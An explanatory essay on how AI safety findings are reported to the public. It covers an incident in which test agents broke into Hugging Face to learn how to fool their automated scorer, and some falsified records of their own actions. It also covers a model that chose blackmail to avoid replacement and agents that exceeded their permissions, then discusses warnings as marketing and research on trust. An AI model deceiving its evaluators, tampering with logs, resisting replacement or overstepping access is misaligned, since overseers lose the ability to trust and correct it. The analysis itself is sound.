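The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI wrote in its first statement that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. The Decoder then reported that they had broken in "to steal solutions".

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came to a different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could apparently have passed by submitting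 the flags they already had.

Both versions involve cheating, but the second is more worrying because the agents were trying to hide what they had done from the system that judged them, rather than just taking a shortcut by stealing answers. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. But METR said that in every case it saw, the agents' stated aim was to trick the automated scorer, not people.

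METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026) about this difference. Her article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, explains that media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test by finding its answers. This is slightly unfair to the media, because OpenAI had given that explanation first and reporters repeated it accurately. However, they tended to omit OpenAI's warning that its findings were preliminary.

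The correction has also been slow to reach OpenAI's own pages. The company added dated updates to its July statement, including a link to the August findings, but none of them mentions the motive, and the original explanation remains below them. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), still lists looking up solutions online as "a primary driver" of the incident. Further down, it says that many agents were still attacking days after they had the right flag.

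Dubach argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that changes to OpenAI's account were not a failure of public reporting, because a dated correction preserves a record of what the company knew and when. That is a good argument for readers who return to the page, but someone who read one news story on 22 July is unlikely to do so.

#### One report, several stories

Reporters emphasised different findings from OpenAI's 37-page document. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the company's failure to act. CyberScoop, a trade publication, led its article *OpenAI* with the finding that the behaviour had emerged in May. Forlini's first takeaway was that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

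Axios chose the most damaging line of the three, and the report supports it. OpenAI wrote mildly in its summary that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response, but the details are more serious. In late May, a team at the company saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal software library as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of that library, and two days later the cybersecurity tests resumed. In this case, someone who saw only the Axios headline was better informed than someone who saw only OpenAI's summary.

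Forlini's article left out some of the qualifications in METR's findings. One omission was minor: it reported METR's figure of more than 70,000 "messages and files" as 70,000 messages. More seriously, it told readers that OpenAI had limited the dates METR could examine, but not that an AI model had done much of the analysis. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and could not read them all. It delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR warned that Sol had made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could have lied without the team noticing.

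### Where the conditions go

Length is part of the problem. The Opus 4 card is 124 pages long, and Nolan and Axios published their stories the day after the model's release. Nobody should expect general readers to absorb a document that long, or reporters to absorb it overnight.

Technical language makes findings harder to report accurately, because an important condition may be expressed in a word that outsiders don't recognise. If a report drops "snapshot" from Apollo's finding, the sentence still makes sense but describes a different model. PC Gamer kept another such word, "rollouts", in its headline, but most readers would have had to guess that it meant runs of the test.

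People who write about a safety finding then choose which parts to pass on. Belshaw was unusually open about this in *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, a blog post about the Opus 4 card. He told readers that he had skipped the detail to share what he considered the most important parts, with his own emphasis added. Willison quoted the card's blackmail passage with its set-up intact. Both men passed on the company's own words, but their readers would have come away with rather different ideas of what the company had found.

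News reports can introduce new mistakes when they retell a finding. Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Models Were Told To Misbehave*, which drew on reports by Bloomberg and other outlets, said that Hugging Face discovered the break-in on 16 July, but that was the day Hugging Face published its notice. The headline is a bigger problem, because it would lead readers to think that the models had done as they were told. OpenAI had asked them to break into test software, but METR found that they were allowed to use only one specified weakness and were told that they would fail if they used anything else.

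Companies could make some of these losses less likely. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic gave the 84% in one paragraph and explained in the next that the model had no other way to avoid replacement. Anyone who quoted only the first paragraph left out that condition, so putting both facts in one sentence would have been safer.

A news report can leave out the conditions of a test even when the company states them in the same sentence as the finding. In a summary of its safety tests, Anthropic began one sentence by saying that the testers had prompted the model towards certain kinds of strategic reasoning and placed it in extreme situations. Quartz started its quotation after those conditions, at "all of the snapshots we tested can be made to act inappropriately".

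## Are companies' warnings about their own models marketing?

When Anthropic explained why it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, it also told future customers how good the model was at finding software flaws. Critics argue that warnings like this are advertising. If they are right, readers should discount the alarming parts of a system card as they would a company's praise for its own product.

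A company's warnings about its own model could be marketing even if the company believes them. It could still profit from choosing when to give a warning, how vividly to describe the danger, and what to ask for at the same time.

### What a company could gain

Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that companies' warnings about AI help to sell it, whether or not anyone intends them to. Companies seeking record valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, he reasons, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause extinction. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He accepts that the danger may be real as well.

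OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar accusation against Anthropic. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared the company to someone who announces he has built a bomb and then offers to sell people a shelter for $100 million. Altman conceded that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. He also runs Anthropic's main competitor, and Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* points out that OpenAI released its own security tool with restricted access not long afterwards.

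A company's warning may also lead to rules that suit the company. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry comes to control its regulator. According to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026), Sacks meant that Anthropic frightens the government into strict rules that Anthropic can easily follow and its smaller rivals cannot.

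Sacks also objects to the timing of the warnings. After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, he said the company had a pattern of using fear to launch products. He cited a blackmail study and GPT-2, a model OpenAI held back in 2019, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worked there. He conceded that the concern about Mythos was more legitimate. The timing of the blackmail result proves little about Anthropic's motives, because the result first appeared in the Opus 4 system card, and system cards are published on launch day.

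### The distraction argument

Other critics think that warnings about the future distract from present harm. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, makes the fullest case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). He starts with the American tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to call for more research instead of fighting the findings on smoking directly. He argues that tobacco companies spread doubt about harm, while AI companies fill public debate with warnings about harm that has not happened yet. In his view, these warnings make discrimination and deepfakes look minor, and make the companies look like the only people able to control what they have made.

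Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events in 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. In March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter on the risk of extinction from AI. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the letter in a speech and praised the American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

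The sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it would also fit if the executives meant what they said and politicians took them seriously. He has no evidence of a joint plan and thinks it more likely that the executives noticed the message was working and kept using it. He also doesn't show that people who hear about extinction become less worried about deepfakes. The Act eventually included special duties for the most powerful models, which would be a surprising result of a campaign to avoid regulation. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* also cites a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, years before he had a chatbot to sell or faced the AI Act.

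The criticism is stronger as a complaint about priorities, although a company that neglects present harms can still be right about catastrophic ones. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that Anthropic's safety policy has from the beginning focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from existing technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* mentions fraud schemes and the theft of Mexican government data among the misuses of Claude. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC, in *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, that the warnings belonged to a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes another part of her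 comments, in which she said that the "look over here" message draws attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

### Evidence of salesmanship

The best evidence that these warnings are marketing comes from inside Anthropic. In March 2026 Willison quoted a member of the company's alignment-science team, who had told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers. The team wanted results "visceral enough to land with people". At least one person involved, then, saw the test as a means of persuasion. But the employee was talking about getting policymakers to take misalignment seriously, not selling Claude, and people often choose vivid examples to argue for what they honestly believe.

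The Mythos announcement also looks promotional in places. According to *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, the word "thousands" appears only once in the system card, referring to transcripts that Anthropic reviewed. The claim about thousands of vulnerabilities appeared in the launch blog post and the Project Glasswing announcement. The card's cybersecurity section gave no count of previously unknown flaws and no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that are not real). Publishing that rate would give attackers little help, unlike publishing a list of unrepaired flaws.

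Some of the figures Anthropic did publish needed careful reading. Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into full working attacks in 72% of attempts, compared with about 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, and nearly all the successes relied on two flaws that Firefox's developers have since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview's success rate fell to 4.4%.

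### Does fear sell?

Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have said far less about catastrophe than Anthropic and OpenAI have. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks there have been too many warnings, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Anthropic, OpenAI cảnh báo rủi ro AI*. If frightening people were good for business, most AI companies would presumably do it, which is a decent argument against the idea that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI in general. The argument is weaker against the charge that they help Anthropic, because competitors often cultivate different reputations. Companies that give their models away for anyone to download also have a commercial reason to play down danger.

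Serazio's own research offers a little evidence that the warnings aren't marketing. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In their commercials, AI companies seem to prefer promoting everyday uses, such as help with a book club, to warning of catastrophe. In a March NBC poll cited by Fast Company, 57% said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, complained on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts that Amodei was fuelling public hostility to AI and making business harder for AI companies. Still, Anthropic reportedly reached annualised revenue of $65 billion in August, up from $47 billion in May, so public dislike has not prevented it from finding customers.

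The link with fundraising is hard to test because Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly always raising money. Amodei published an optimistic essay about AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, while Anthropic was raising money in 2024. But in June 2026, both companies talked about a possible slowdown around the time they announced preliminary filings to sell shares to the public. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, said the talk struck him as "pre-IPO marketing", according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*.

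Anthropic's October prospectus is a better place to look, because it was written for investors. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* notes that the risk section, which includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", takes up nearly a third of the document, more than double the space given to describing the business. But Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list many risks before going public. They no doubt do this partly because shareholders can sue over risks they leave out. Despite the section's length, thezvi found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If Anthropic considered extinction its best sales pitch, it would probably have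 said more about it to investors.

The evidence for the charge of regulatory capture is also mixed. Amodei replied to Sacks and Baker that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and spare smaller ones. SB 53 fits that description, since it puts its heavier duties on the largest companies. The charge is more plausible when it is about who checks the companies. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said in September that AI companies want to write the audit criteria and choose the evaluators themselves.

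Some of the people giving warnings have little to gain. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after four months and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The head of Anthropic's alignment-science work, who is still at the company, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the odds of that in the next decade at over 10%. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up millions of dollars of OpenAI shares to speak freely. These cases are hard to explain as a publicity campaign, though a company can benefit from its employees' sincere fears.

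### Warnings that cost something

A company can issue a warning it doesn't believe, so its actions are better evidence of what it believes. Economists call an action a costly signal when it would be worth taking for a sincere person but not for an insincere one. Withholding Mythos Preview was a fairly weak signal by this standard. Anthropic gave up whatever revenue a public release would have brought, but it gained a great deal of attention and some prestigious partners, and it has since widened access. It gave up even less if the model wasn't ready for general release or if Anthropic lacked the computing power to run it for everyone, and outsiders can't tell whether either was true.

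OpenAI's training pauses are harder to explain as publicity, because each followed an embarrassing failure. Kahn reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer. In September it paused training of its most capable models again after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Lost training time is expensive in an industry where OpenAI and Anthropic each release a model every four to six weeks.

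But a company with no fear of extinction would also stop to repair systems that had let its agents attack another business, if only to avoid lawsuits and new laws. The second pause was also short. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone who cited the pause as proof of sincerity in mid-October did so after it had ended.

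OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the most convincing of these acts. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the company called off the release after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version. That left OpenAI without an update to its best product for several weeks while it competed with Anthropic for business customers. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization", and businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its permissions.

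In February 2026, Anthropic removed a promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, which counts against the company. According to Daily Sabah, the revised policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, in two columns. Khlaaf said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. In June, Anthropic proposed a worldwide suspension of frontier development, on the condition that no competitor took advantage of it. Few people expect anyone to meet that condition soon, so Anthropic gave up almost nothing by making the offer.

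A promise to pause also requires no sacrifice until it applies, and Anthropic withdrew this one as competition grew. The withdrawal is good evidence that the company won't accept the disadvantages of stopping alone, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't believe its own warnings. A company that thought the danger was hype would keep building, but so might one that feared what a less careful rival would do with the lead.

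### How far to believe a warning

The value of a warning depends on how often the company would give the same warning about a harmless model. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that its developer warns about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a warning should raise her estimate to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 69%. The table repeats the calculation for other warning rates, and for cases where the developer says nothing. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

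| Developer's habit | Reader's belief beforehand | After the statement | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones | 20% that the model is dangerous | 69% | 3% |
| Warns about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones | 20% that the model is dangerous | 27% | 6% |
| Announces "safe" for 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones | 80% that the model is safe | 83% | 50% |

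A developer that uses warnings as advertising belongs in the second row. Its warning is much weaker evidence than the first row's, but it still raises the reader's belief from 20% to 27%. The warning would be worthless only if the developer gave it just as often for harmless models as for dangerous ones. The computer scientist Newport came close to assuming this in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, when he proposed that people almost entirely discount AI companies' own claims for now. That seems too strong, because the companies know things that outsiders don't, and Axios points out that they work with new models weeks before the public sees them.

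Nobody knows how often these warnings are false alarms. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 looks like one, since the company eventually released the model and, according to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, nothing much happened except greater curiosity about OpenAI. But a quiet outcome doesn't always mean that a warning was false. If Anthropic's partners repair the flaws that Mythos Preview found before criminals can use them, nothing much will happen even if the warning was correct.

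A motive to exaggerate is a reason to expect more false alarms, but it doesn't show that a particular alarm is false. Whether Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws doesn't depend on what Anthropic hoped to gain by announcing it. Among the accusers, Altman competes with Anthropic, Baker invests in technology, and Sacks wants less regulation, but these interests don't show that they are wrong about Anthropic either.

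Anyone who dismisses warnings as marketing has at least as much reason to doubt reassurances. A company with a model to sell has an obvious reason to call it safe. In the third row of the table, that announcement raises the reader's confidence by only three points, but if the company declines to make it, the reader's confidence falls by thirty. By that reasoning, OpenAI told the public more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra than it could have by declaring the model safe.

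## Does admitting uncertainty and risk lower trust?

In experiments on official statistics, admitting uncertainty precisely slightly lowered trust in the figure and barely lowered trust in the people who produced it, while admitting it vaguely lowered trust considerably more. Admitting the drawbacks of a vaccine or a power plant sometimes raised trust, though it could also make people less willing to support the vaccine or plant. Nearly all of this evidence comes from outside AI, and none of the experiments below used a system card.

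### A range or a vague caveat

Scientists and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they expect the public to mistake it for incompetence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and in a fifth experiment on the BBC News website. The researchers asked separately about trust in the numbers presented and trust in their source.

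In the first experiment, people in Britain read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the estimate and a sentence saying that it was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The drop after the vague sentence was large (d = 0.75, or three-quarters of a standard deviation), while the drop after the range was not statistically significant. The vague sentence also slightly reduced trust in the people who had written the report, but the range didn't.

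| Experiment | People | Vague caveat: trust in the number | Range beside the estimate: trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unemployment, tigers, temperature | 1,122 | Fell (d = 0.75) | No significant change | Fell after the vague caveat only (d = 0.28) |
| 2. Unemployment, with different amounts of uncertainty | 877 | Fell | No significant change | No significant change |
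| 3. Unemployment, as a news story | 1,200 | Fell (d about 0.36) | No significant change | No significant change |
| 4. Migration, as a news story | 1,050 | Fell (d = 0.42) | No significant change | No significant change |
| 5. BBC News website | 1,531 | Not tested | No significant change | No significant change |

When the researchers pooled the four online experiments, they found that a range lowered trust in the number by d = 0.15, so "no significant change" doesn't mean that the range had no effect. The vague caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 with the range, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.21 with the vague caveat.

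A small fall in trust in the number is also reasonable, because someone who had taken 1,484,000 as an exact count should rely on it a bit less after learning that it wasn't. It is odder that the vague sentence lowered trust more than the range did, even though it told people less. The researchers guess that a precise range makes the admission look less like incompetence.

The format also affected trust in the third experiment, where a news story reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" barely changed trust in the figure, but adding "±99,000", which describes the same interval, lowered it. So did giving the range without the central estimate. The word "estimated" had no effect on trust, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. In the fourth experiment, though, the plus-or-minus format did not significantly lower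 trust, so the difference between the two ways of writing an interval may not be real.

The second experiment is less encouraging for anyone who wants trust to be well placed. The researchers halved the width of the range for some people and doubled it for others, but the groups judged the number to be about equally uncertain. Readers noticed the range but couldn't tell whether it was wide. A system card that gives a range without explaining whether it is wide for that kind of test would probably have the same problem.

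The fourth experiment tested migration figures, a subject Britons disagree about, on a sample that matched the British population on age, gender and region. People with negative attitudes to immigration were less trusting of the figures and of the civil servants responsible for them, but they reacted to the caveats in the same way as everyone else. The caveats did not change trust in government statistics in general.

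In the BBC test, visitors to the website on 15 October 2019 saw one of three versions of a real story about unemployment. The story gave the rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. The test did not include the vague caveat, so it confirmed that ranges are fairly harmless but could not show whether vague caveats reduce trust in real news.

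The BBC readers who answered the survey were mostly men with degrees, and they rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7. AI companies start with far less trust. A suspicious reader might see a range as a way of hiding something, or might be pleasantly surprised by it. There was little sign of the second reaction in Britain, as admitting uncertainty did not significantly raise trust in the number or its source in any of the five experiments.

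### When the evidence is weak

A range shows how precise a measurement is, assuming the study was well designed, but it doesn't tell readers whether it was. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tested how people respond when they learn that the evidence itself is poor. They showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevented the spread of COVID-19, with the quality of the evidence labelled "high", labelled "low" or not mentioned.

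People who saw the quality of the evidence labelled "low" trusted the information less than people who saw no label (d = 0.25), and thought eye protection was less effective. The "high" label made no significant difference. People who saw no label had apparently assumed that the evidence was good.

This is a strong argument for disclosing that evidence is weak, and also a reason a company might not want to. If readers of a system card make the same assumption, a company that reports an impressive test result but not the test's weaknesses will get more trust than the result deserves. A "low quality" label would correct the mistake by lowering trust.

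### Drawbacks as well as benefits

Companies also have to decide whether a system card should inform readers or persuade them. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared these two styles in Britain. They rewrote persuasive official texts about COVID-19 vaccines and nuclear power to be more balanced. The new versions covered the risks as well as the benefits, described the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings in advance.

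The vaccine study took place in April 2021, with people who had not yet been vaccinated. The persuasive text came from the National Health Service website and called the vaccines "safe and effective". The balanced text presented vaccination as a choice and gave trial results and side-effect rates. Average trust in the information was 5.28 out of 7 for the persuasive text and 5.39 for the balanced one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups were also about equally willing to get vaccinated.

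In the nuclear study, 1,034 people read either a balanced or a persuasive text about building a new power plant. Those who read the balanced text trusted the information more (4.92 against 4.70) and its producers more (4.63 against 4.35). But those who read the persuasive text supported the plant more. Kerr and colleagues couldn't tell whether the persuasive text had raised support or the balanced one had lowered it, because they didn't know how much support there would have been without either.

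In both studies, the gain in trust came from readers who started out neutral or negative about the subject. Most people in the vaccine study already thought the vaccines were safe and effective, which helps explain why the average barely moved. Among the most enthusiastic 14%, the persuasive text did slightly better.

In the migration experiment, by contrast, people's prior attitudes didn't affect how they reacted to uncertainty. This is probably because a range around a migration figure doesn't favour either side, whereas a list of a vaccine's side effects partly supports the views of people who dislike vaccines. If so, a company that admits real drawbacks in a system card might gain some trust among people who are wary of AI. However, the British texts didn't name a source, while a system card carries the company's name.

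*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, by Petersen, Bor and colleagues, reports a clearer conflict between trust and acceptance. The experiments had more than 13,000 participants, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Openness about a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to accept the vaccine, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

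Openness reduced acceptance in these experiments but not in the British vaccine study. The effect probably depends on what is disclosed. An honest account of a vaccine with high efficacy and mostly mild side effects is largely good news, but the same honesty about a worse vaccine should put people off.

The same conflict would be more awkward for an AI company than for a health authority. A health authority can argue that keeping long-term trust is worth a few lost vaccinations, because it will need people to listen in the next epidemic. A company that describes its model's faults may lose a sale this month, and any trust it gains may not benefit it for years, if ever.

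### The nearest evidence from AI

Some experiments have tested openness by AI companies, or openness about AI, but they did not test the admission of risk. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked 600 people in Singapore to grade imaginary companies. Five short statements described each company, one each about its attitude to society, the standards it followed, its data, the reliability of its technology and its transparency. Every statement had a good, a middling and a bad version, which gave 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible companies. Each person graded 40, and the researchers treated the first 13 as practice and left them out of the main analysis.

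Transparency raised a company's grade the most. A company that gave "full explanations" of how its technology worked got a grade 1.8 points higher than one that gave none, and "selective explanations" added 0.9 points. Thinking about the benefits to society and listening to customers added 1.5 points. Having technology that could handle a variety of complex environments added only 0.1.

But participants read only that the company provided an explanation, not the explanation itself. The study therefore measured how much people like the idea of an open company, much as polls on mandatory disclosure do. It doesn't show how they would react to a 200-page explanation that described a blackmail attempt.

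*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports a spring 2024 experiment in which 1,491 Americans read three short passages about advances in language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI in all three areas, and half read about other science. Trust in the AI advances was lower than trust in the other advances by 0.75 standard deviations in language, 0.23 in medicine and 1.22 in dating.

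These results don't show that learning about AI lowers trust. The study had no group that read nothing, so trust in AI might have risen in all three areas and still ended up below trust in the other science. The passages also differed in more than whether they mentioned AI. In the dating pair, one passage was about relationships with chatbots and the other about the brain chemistry of romantic love. Someone can dislike the first and believe the second without distrusting AI in general. The medical passages, about an algorithm for detecting cervical cancer and an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, were better matched, and the gap between them was the smallest.

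Other studies examine people who admit to using AI. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments involving professors, supervisors, investment funds and others. Those who disclosed that they had used AI in their work were trusted less than those who did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but those exposed by someone else were trusted even less. The researchers attribute the loss of trust to people seeing work done with AI as less legitimate.

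This does not show that AI companies lose trust by reporting risks. A professor who admits that AI marked her students' essays reveals that she did less of the work than they had assumed. Everyone already knows that OpenAI uses AI. When it reports that a model has a dangerous capability, readers learn about the product and also see that OpenAI is willing to report bad news, which could count in its favour.

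The amount of detail may matter in both cases. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people news articles that AI had helped to write. A one-line notice about the use of AI didn't lower trust, but a detailed notice did, even though it mentioned that human editors had checked the article. About two-thirds of the participants nevertheless preferred the detailed notices. Participants also checked the articles' sources more often when there was a notice, which is a sign of lower trust but also something a careful reader should do. The sample was small, and everyone read articles without notices first, so the order may have affected the results.

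### The case against openness

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be open, transparent or even honest with the public. He wants people to believe what is true, and he thinks openness can make that harder.

Most people can't check a claim about the climate. They accept it because they think scientific institutions have good standards and the claim has met them. Openness about how those institutions really work helps if people know what good science looks like. If they imagine competent scientists never disagree or use their judgement, an accurate account of ordinary research will look like a scandal, and they will stop trusting trustworthy scientists.

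Invented figures for an AI company show how this could happen. A reader is 80% sure that a developer is competent at safety testing. The developer then discloses that its staff disagreed about how to rate a model's risk. Suppose such disagreements occur at 80% of competent developers and 60% of incompetent ones, because risk is difficult to rate. The disclosure should then raise her confidence slightly, to 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 84%. But if she wrongly believes that only 10% of competent developers have such disagreements, the same reasoning will lower her confidence to 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 40%.

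Alfred Moore replies that experts are poor judges of what the public can cope with. Moore (2018) recalls a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. He points out that experts often distrust the public, although the common complaint is that the public distrusts experts. The experiments with ranges support him, since trust didn't collapse as feared. The experiment with "low quality" labels partly supports John, because trust did fall, although for a good reason.

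Other philosophers reject John's conclusion more directly. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, calls him an epistemic paternalist, someone who would manage what people know for their own good, and objects that his position allows experts to lie to keep the public's trust. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, thinks John's arguments look weak once science journalism is taken into account. Journalists make it harder to keep disagreements hidden, and an institution that hides them may later have to explain both the disagreements and why it hid them.

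*Lying increases trust in science* accepts much of John's account of the problem but proposes a different remedy. It argues that transparency about good news raises trust and transparency about bad news lowers it, so an institution that cared only about trust would have reason to lie. The article attributes this to the public's idealised view of science as infallible, and recommends correcting that view through education. In the invented example, this would mean teaching the reader that competent developers often disagree about ratings, so that she would no longer be alarmed when a developer disclosed such disagreement.

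Withholding information can also lower trust, which John's argument can obscure. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) warns that trust erodes when people suspect that someone is keeping information from them for their own good. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, provides some evidence for this. Of these, 265 said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of the 265 felt that key information was missing, such as information about harms and uncertainties, and about 91% complained that the communication was incomprehensible. People aren't always right about what changed their minds, and someone who already disliked vaccines might want to blame the government. Still, the complaint about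 incomprehensible communication suggests that a longer system card isn't automatically a more open one.

John's argument is also much weaker for AI companies than for climate science, because it defends protecting trust that people are right to have. Climate science has a large body of research by people at competing institutions, while an AI company often tests its own product and decides whether it passed. If the company's testing is poor, hiding the details protects trust it doesn't deserve, and outsiders need those details to find out whether the testing is poor.

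### One sentence, written three ways

The British experiments on official statistics suggest how readers might react to different versions of the same finding in a system card. Suppose a model gave harmful help in 40 of 1,000 test conversations, or 4%. The usual formula for a 95% range, 0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), gives 2.8% to 5.2%. The predictions in the table are extrapolations from those experiments, and nobody has tested the sentences in it.

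| Invented sentence | Likely trust in the figure | Likely trust in the company |
|---|---|---|
| "The model gave harmful help in 4% of test conversations." | Highest, and probably a little too high | The baseline |
| "The model gave harmful help in 4% of test conversations, but this figure is uncertain and could be higher or lower." | Lower by about half a standard deviation | Slightly lower |
| "The model gave harmful help in 4% of test conversations (range between 2.8% and 5.2%)." | Slightly lower | About the same |

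The second sentence might do worse for an AI company than it did for government statisticians. Readers of the unemployment story had no particular reason to think the true figure was higher rather than lower. A reader who distrusts an AI company may well take "could be higher or lower" to mean "higher". An opponent of the company could also quote the caveat alone.

The third sentence, which looks like the best of the three, could mislead people in a different way, because its range covers only the chance error from testing 1,000 conversations instead of a million. The testers may also have written unrealistic conversations, or the model may have behaved better because it recognised a test. These are often the larger doubts about a safety result, and a company can't use a formula to put a range on them.

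A more honest version would keep the range and add, "The testers wrote these conversations themselves, so the rate in real use may be very different." Going by the experiment with "low quality" labels, readers would then trust the figure somewhat less, and their lower trust would be justified.

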